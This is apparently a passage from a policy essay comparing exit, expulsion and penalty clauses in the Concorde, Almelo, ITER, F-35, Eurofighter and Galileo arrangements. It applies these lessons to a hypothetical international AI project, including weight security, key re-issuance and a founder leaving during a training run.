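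| | Concorde, 1962 | Almelo, 1970 | ITER, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may leave | No exit clause | Any of the three governments | Any member except the EU, as host |
| Earliest notice | – | After ten years (July 1981) | After ten years (October 2017) |
| Time from notice to exit | – | One year | One to two years |
| What the leaver owes | – | Whatever the partners negotiate | Its full share of construction, plus dismantling if it leaves while the reactor is operating |
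| What continues after exit | – | Secrecy, inspections and the duty not to spread nuclear weapons | Licences, and other rights and duties that already exist |
| Expelling a partner | No clause | No clause | No clause |

Britain had reportedly wanted a binding Concorde treaty because it feared that France would pull out. But Harold Wilson's Labour government, which took office in October 1964, wanted to cancel the aircraft to save money. Its lawyers warned that France could take Britain to the International Court of Justice and might win heavy damages, so the government backed down in January 1965. The development cost, which officials had estimated at £150–170 million in 1962, eventually passed £1 billion, and only British Airways and Air France bought the aircraft. A fixed penalty for leaving might have been better for both countries, since Britain could have compared it with the cost of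 continuing.

The Almelo partners agreed that none of them could leave for the first ten years, while they pooled their know-how and built the first plants. If a partner leaves after that, the treaty has no formula for dividing the money or the centrifuges, and only requires the partners to negotiate promptly. The rules on secrecy, inspections and the weapons ban don't depend on those talks. They stay in force until the partners agree on replacements, so a departing partner gains nothing by stalling.

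But Article XVII, which keeps these duties in force, omits the duties not to compete with the joint company and to use shared know-how only for the joint project. A departing partner could argue that it was free to build its own commercial plant with what it had learned. No government has left, so this argument is untested.

ITER's members did settle what a departing member owes. If the reactor costs €25 billion, a member with a one-eleventh share owes about €2.3 billion whether it stays or leaves. But a member that left before research starts, which ITER expects in 2034, would apparently pay nothing towards dismantling. The EU can't leave, since the others could hardly take over a nuclear site in France. Leaving was much cheaper before construction began. The United States left during the design phase in 1999 and rejoined in 2003.

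F-35 partners negotiate how much a departing partner owes when it wants to leave. An official told Canada's defence committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that a partner who left and bought no aircraft would have to compensate the others, because they had counted on its money for development and tooling. Canada had promised $550 million over the life of the programme. A partner who left but still wanted the aircraft would have to buy it through the American government's foreign sales system and pay the fees. The official couldn't say how much the compensation would be, but said it would not be insignificant.

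### France had another aircraft and Germany did not

France left the group that became Eurofighter in August 1985, three years before the others signed the main development contract, so it had little to repay. It wanted a lighter aircraft that could land on a carrier, with a French engine and a French-led design. Dassault was already building a demonstrator, the Rafale A, which flew in July 1986. Spain joined the remaining three countries within weeks, so France's exit did them little harm either.

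Going alone may have cost France less than the square-root rule implies. Its planned 286 Rafales came to about €46 billion, or €160 million each including development. Britain's Typhoons cost £126 million each, roughly €145 million at the exchange rate of the time. On these figures France paid about a tenth more per aircraft, whereas under the rule a country working alone would pay twice as much as each of four partners. The comparison is rough because the two governments count costs differently and France could spread development over more aircraft.

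Germany tried to leave later and found it harder. In 1992 its defence minister, Volker Rühe, announced that Germany would not go on to produce the aircraft. Reunification was expensive, and the Soviet air force no longer posed the threat the Eurofighter was designed to meet. But Germany had no demonstrator of its own, many jobs depended on the programme, and the partners had agreed penalties for leaving that German officials had reportedly helped design.

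Rühe stayed and bargained, and in December 1992 the four governments agreed on a cheaper version, the Eurofighter 2000, which let Germany leave out some of the equipment. Germany later cut its order as well. Germany could not easily have left, but its threat to leave still worked fairly well, probably because the other partners would have had to cover a third of the programme.

### How the United States removed Turkey

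According to a later agreement published on govinfo, Turkey was a party to the F-35 production agreement that took effect on 31 December 2006. In July 2019 it received the Russian S-400, an air defence system whose radar might have become able to detect the F-35. The United States removed Turkey from the programme within days. Turkey protested that the agreement gave no partner the right to expel another, but the protest had little effect because the Americans held the main contracts, the source code and the finished aircraft. The remaining partners then signed a new agreement without Turkey.

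Moving Turkey's work took longer. Turkish firms made more than 900 components and did an estimated 6–7% of the work (Newdick, 2026, *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*). Turkish Aerospace Industries was a second source for the centre fuselage, so another factory already made it, but the Pentagon had to find and approve new suppliers for many other parts. It hoped to finish by March 2020 but did not phase out most of the Turkish contracts until 2022, so Turkey kept supplying parts for an aircraft it could no longer buy.

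The Pentagon estimated that moving Turkey's F-35 work elsewhere would cost $500–600 million and that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in orders. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion towards the programme and its aircraft. The US Air Force bought eight of the jets meant for Turkey, and six more have been in storage in the United States for over seven years, according to bankingnews.gr's *Turkey set to reclaim first six F-35 fighters in 2026* (2026).

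Turkey might now get some of this back. On 1 December 2026 Donald Trump said that the United States would give Turkey its F-35s because it had agreed to get rid of the S-400s (Aviation Week, *Trump Green-Lights F-35s For Turkey*, 2026). Newdick reports that the State Department's position has not changed, because American law forbids the transfer while Turkey has the S-400s. Turkey also has to find someone to take the missiles, and in October ENIKOS's *Ιδού τα αποθηκευμένα τουρκικά F-35* (2026) reported that Russia was blocking their transfer to a third country.

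Turkey could return to the F-35 programme after agreeing to give up its S-400s (Satam, 2026, *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s*). Buying the aircraft would be much easier for Turkey than winning back its share of the work, which other firms now do and will want to keep.

### Britain and the Galileo keys

Britain lost access to the Public Regulated Service, the encrypted signal of the EU's Galileo satellite navigation system, because it left the EU. Armed forces and emergency services use this signal, which is harder to jam or fake than the ordinary one open to anyone. Britain had paid about £1.2 billion, roughly 12% of Galileo's cost, and a company in Guildford had built the navigation equipment for most of the satellites.

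EU rules, which Britain had helped to write, let non-members use Galileo's encrypted signal only if they negotiated an agreement. The EU was willing to discuss letting British forces use the signal, but not letting British firms and officials work on its security. In November 2018 Theresa May said that Britain would not rely on a system whose security it could not check. The government set aside £92 million to study a British alternative, which might have cost £3–5 billion. It dropped the idea in 2020.

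The EU could easily cut Britain off from Galileo's encrypted signal because receivers need secret keys to read it, and the EU controls who gets them. The EU still had to move a back-up security centre from England to Spain and find new suppliers. The satellites with British equipment stayed in orbit and kept working for the EU. Britain kept its engineers' skills but had no navigation satellites of its own to use them on.

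### Why Russia is still in ITER

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU shut it out of most joint research programmes. Russia stayed in ITER because a member may leave but the others cannot expel it (Andersen 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*). According to TASS, CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and decided that June not to renew its cooperation agreements with Russia after 2024. CERN could let its agreements expire, but ITER's runs for 35 years.

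An expulsion clause might not have changed much, because the other members need Russian parts. These include gyrotrons (devices that heat the fuel with microwaves), wall panels and one of the large ring magnets (ITER, 2026). In December 2026 Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) reported that Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, had ruled out continuing the project without Russia. He said this to a Russian state news agency at a congress in St Petersburg. Not all of Russia's parts are unique, since Japan, Europe and India also make gyrotrons for ITER, but starting again with another supplier would take years.

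In a 2025 question to the European Commission, *Russia's involvement in ITER*, Teodorescu Måwe called Russia's membership deeply problematic but accepted that excluding one party would endanger the whole project. The EU's auditors warned that Russia's duty to deliver parts creates a risk of further delay and cost, according to Science|Business. So far, though, ITER and Russia have grown closer. ITER signed a cooperation agreement with Moscow's Kurchatov Institute in June 2026, and ПРАЙМ's *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026) reports that Russians will take several management posts.

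Russia's membership will matter more in the 2030s. The agreement expires in October 2042, and its last five years are for shutting the reactor down. ITER doesn't expect to run on full fusion fuel until 2039, so under the present dates the shutdown would begin before the main experiments. The Council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously by October 2036. Russia, like every other member, will therefore be able to demand something in return for its consent.

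Requiring unanimity also makes it hard for a former partner to return. Britain took part in ITER through the EU's nuclear research body, left that body with Brexit, and decided in 2023 not to rejoin. Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* reports that even a looser association with ITER would need the agreement of every member, including Russia.

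### What an AI partner could leave with

An AI partner would be freer to leave than most of these governments were. The money it had already spent would give it less reason to stay, because models go out of date quickly and each new one needs a new payment. A founder could reconsider its membership before each large training run, as governments did between the phases of FCAS. Most contributions, such as evaluations or cleaned data, would also be easier to replace than a reactor magnet. A Dutch contribution would be an exception, because ASML makes chipmaking machines that nobody else can supply. A French one would be another if Mistral trained the shared model.

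A founder with a good laboratory at home could leave as France did in 1985, but with far more of the joint product. Its researchers would know which training methods worked, and it might have a copy of the weights. By contrast, Turkey left the F-35 programme with no usable aircraft, and Britain left Galileo without a key.

A government can recall its own officials, but it can't easily make private researchers come home. The project could employ staff directly and promise them the right to keep living and working in another member state if their government left. This would keep some of the know-how in the project, but a government might be slower to send its best researchers if it suspected they would stay abroad.

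BAE's exit from Airbus was much cleaner, because it sold its shares and left the wing factories with the company. A jointly owned AI company could offer a departing founder the same arrangement, with the founder taking cash and no model weights. To discourage the founder from keeping a copy, the company could pay in instalments over several years and stop paying if the founder broke its promises.

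Those promises would have to outlast membership. The table sets out the ones that matter most.

| Duty after leaving | Nearest precedent | Could the others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights and methods secret | Almelo's continuing secrecy rules | Hardly, since a copy leaves nothing missing |
| Accept inspections of large data centres | Almelo's continuing safeguards | Partly, since large sites are hard to hide |
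| Pay for commitments already made | ITER's construction shares | Yes |
| Go on licensing technology that the project uses | ITER's surviving licences | Yes |
| Not train a rival model for a year | None, since Almelo's ban on competing isn't among its surviving duties | Partly, through power use and chip purchases |

The partners should copy Almelo's default, under which the old duties continue until everyone agrees on new ones, but they should add a rule that Almelo lacks, limiting how soon a departing partner can compete with the project. MacAskill wants members to stop training frontier models outside the project, and a founder would give up very little by agreeing to that if it could leave and start its own run the same day. A government that leaves to build its own model won't accept a permanent ban, but it might accept a one-year wait for runs above a certain size, such as MacAskill's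 limit of 10²⁷ operations for outsiders.

An AI treaty also needs a way to expel a member, which none of the three treaties in the first table has. Founders could suspend a member's access at once if it leaked the weights or attacked another founder, then expel it by a vote of six of the other eight. This would work against a small member but would mean little against the United States, since the others would lose most of the project's money and probably the laboratory too.

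### Issuing new keys

If the founders had split the key to the stored weights among nine governments, a departing government would still have its share. The remaining holders would have to make that share useless as soon as the government left, which they can do without ever putting the key together.

In the small example with a key of 7, the three holders had the numbers 10, 13 and 16, from the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. If the third holder leaves, the other two pick a random line that passes through zero, say *y* = 2*x*, and each adds its value at their own position. The first holder's 10 becomes 12 and the second's 13 becomes 17. The line through their new numbers still gives 7. If the leaver combined the old 16 with the first holder's new 12, the line through those two points would give 10, the wrong key.

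The old shares still work together, so the remaining holders must destroy theirs. They should also encrypt the next model with a new key. Anyone who has kept the old encrypted file could still open it with six old shares, and nobody can prove that a government has deleted its share.

A departure can also make it easier to block access. Under MacAskill's two-thirds rule, six of nine founders must agree, and six must still agree when only eight remain, so three governments could block access instead of four. The founders should set the thresholds for a smaller group in advance, because a founder that wants a veto might otherwise welcome someone else's departure.

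### Why old weights are only partly reassuring

New keys don't help if the departing partner already has readable weights, but the copy will fall behind newer models. In the projections by Abecassis and colleagues, the cost of the leading training run grows 2.4 times a year. If a stolen model cost as much as the leading run when the partner left, its cost would equal 42% of the leading run's a year later, 17% after two years and 7% after three. After a year or two, companies may also be publishing models that are just as good, which would leave the copy worth little to a ministry or a business.

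The danger from a departing partner's copy of a model falls more slowly than its commercial value. A model that can help someone design a pathogen can still do so after better models appear. Defenders can fix software that an old model can attack, but they can't update people's immune systems in the same way. The partner could also remove the safeguards, and better software around the model, such as tools that let it work longer without help, may make it more capable than it was when the partner left.

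Old weights are also useful to a developer. The departing partner could continue training them with newer methods, which would cost much less than training from scratch, or use the model to write training data for a successor. The weights become outdated quickly only if someone keeps building better models. MacAskill's project is meant to have no close rivals, so if it paused for safety reasons, a founder that had left with the weights could catch up while the others waited.

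### A founder leaves during a training run

Suppose five founders each own one of five equal data centres and train one model across all of them. The run should take 100 days, and on day 40 one founder announces that it is leaving. The whole cluster costs $10.8 billion, the figure Abecassis and colleagues project for 2027, which is about $7.4 million a day when spread over four years.

If the founder gives a year's notice, as the Treaty of Almelo requires, and honours it, this run is unaffected. It finishes 60 days into the notice period, and the project has another ten months to find a new site. A treaty could go further and forbid a host to leave at all, as ITER's does, or at least until a run has finished.

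If the founder instead closes its site that day, engineers have to restart from the last saved copy on the other four sites, which might take ten days. The remaining 60 days of work then take 75, because the project has only four fifths of its chips, so the model is 25 days late. At CFG's growth rate of 3.5 times a year, the cost of matching the frontier rises by about 9% in that time.

The extra bill is modest. The four remaining sites stand idle for ten days, which costs $59 million, and their owners have to supply the computing that the leaver had promised, worth another $89 million. A deposit of $150 million from each host, kept in another member's bank, would cover it. (If the project had paid for the chips in the leaver's data centre, it would also lose equipment worth up to $2.2 billion.)

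The founder may also keep its copy of the unfinished model, and a deposit of that size would not deter it. At 40% complete, the run has cost about as much as the leading run of a year earlier. The founder could finish it in 300 days with its own fifth of the chips, about seven months after the other four finished theirs. It would also have to do the post-training itself, though its returning staff might know how by then.

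Weekly permits for the chips would only interrupt this, because the founder could copy the weights and finish the run on chips bought elsewhere. Until sealed hardware can prevent the copying, the safest rule is to put readable weights only in countries the partners would still trust after a quarrel. This means fewer hosts and more anger among the members who don't get a data centre.

The figures change a great deal with a larger host. If the United States left on day 40 with the half of the data centres that MacAskill's plan gives it, each side would need 120 days to finish the model. But the United States would probably also have the engineers and more spare chips. The other founders would have a claim for damages, as France would have had against Britain in 1965. The British government gave way because the damages were large compared with what it hoped to save, but a government that expected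 to control the most powerful technology in the world would probably pay them.
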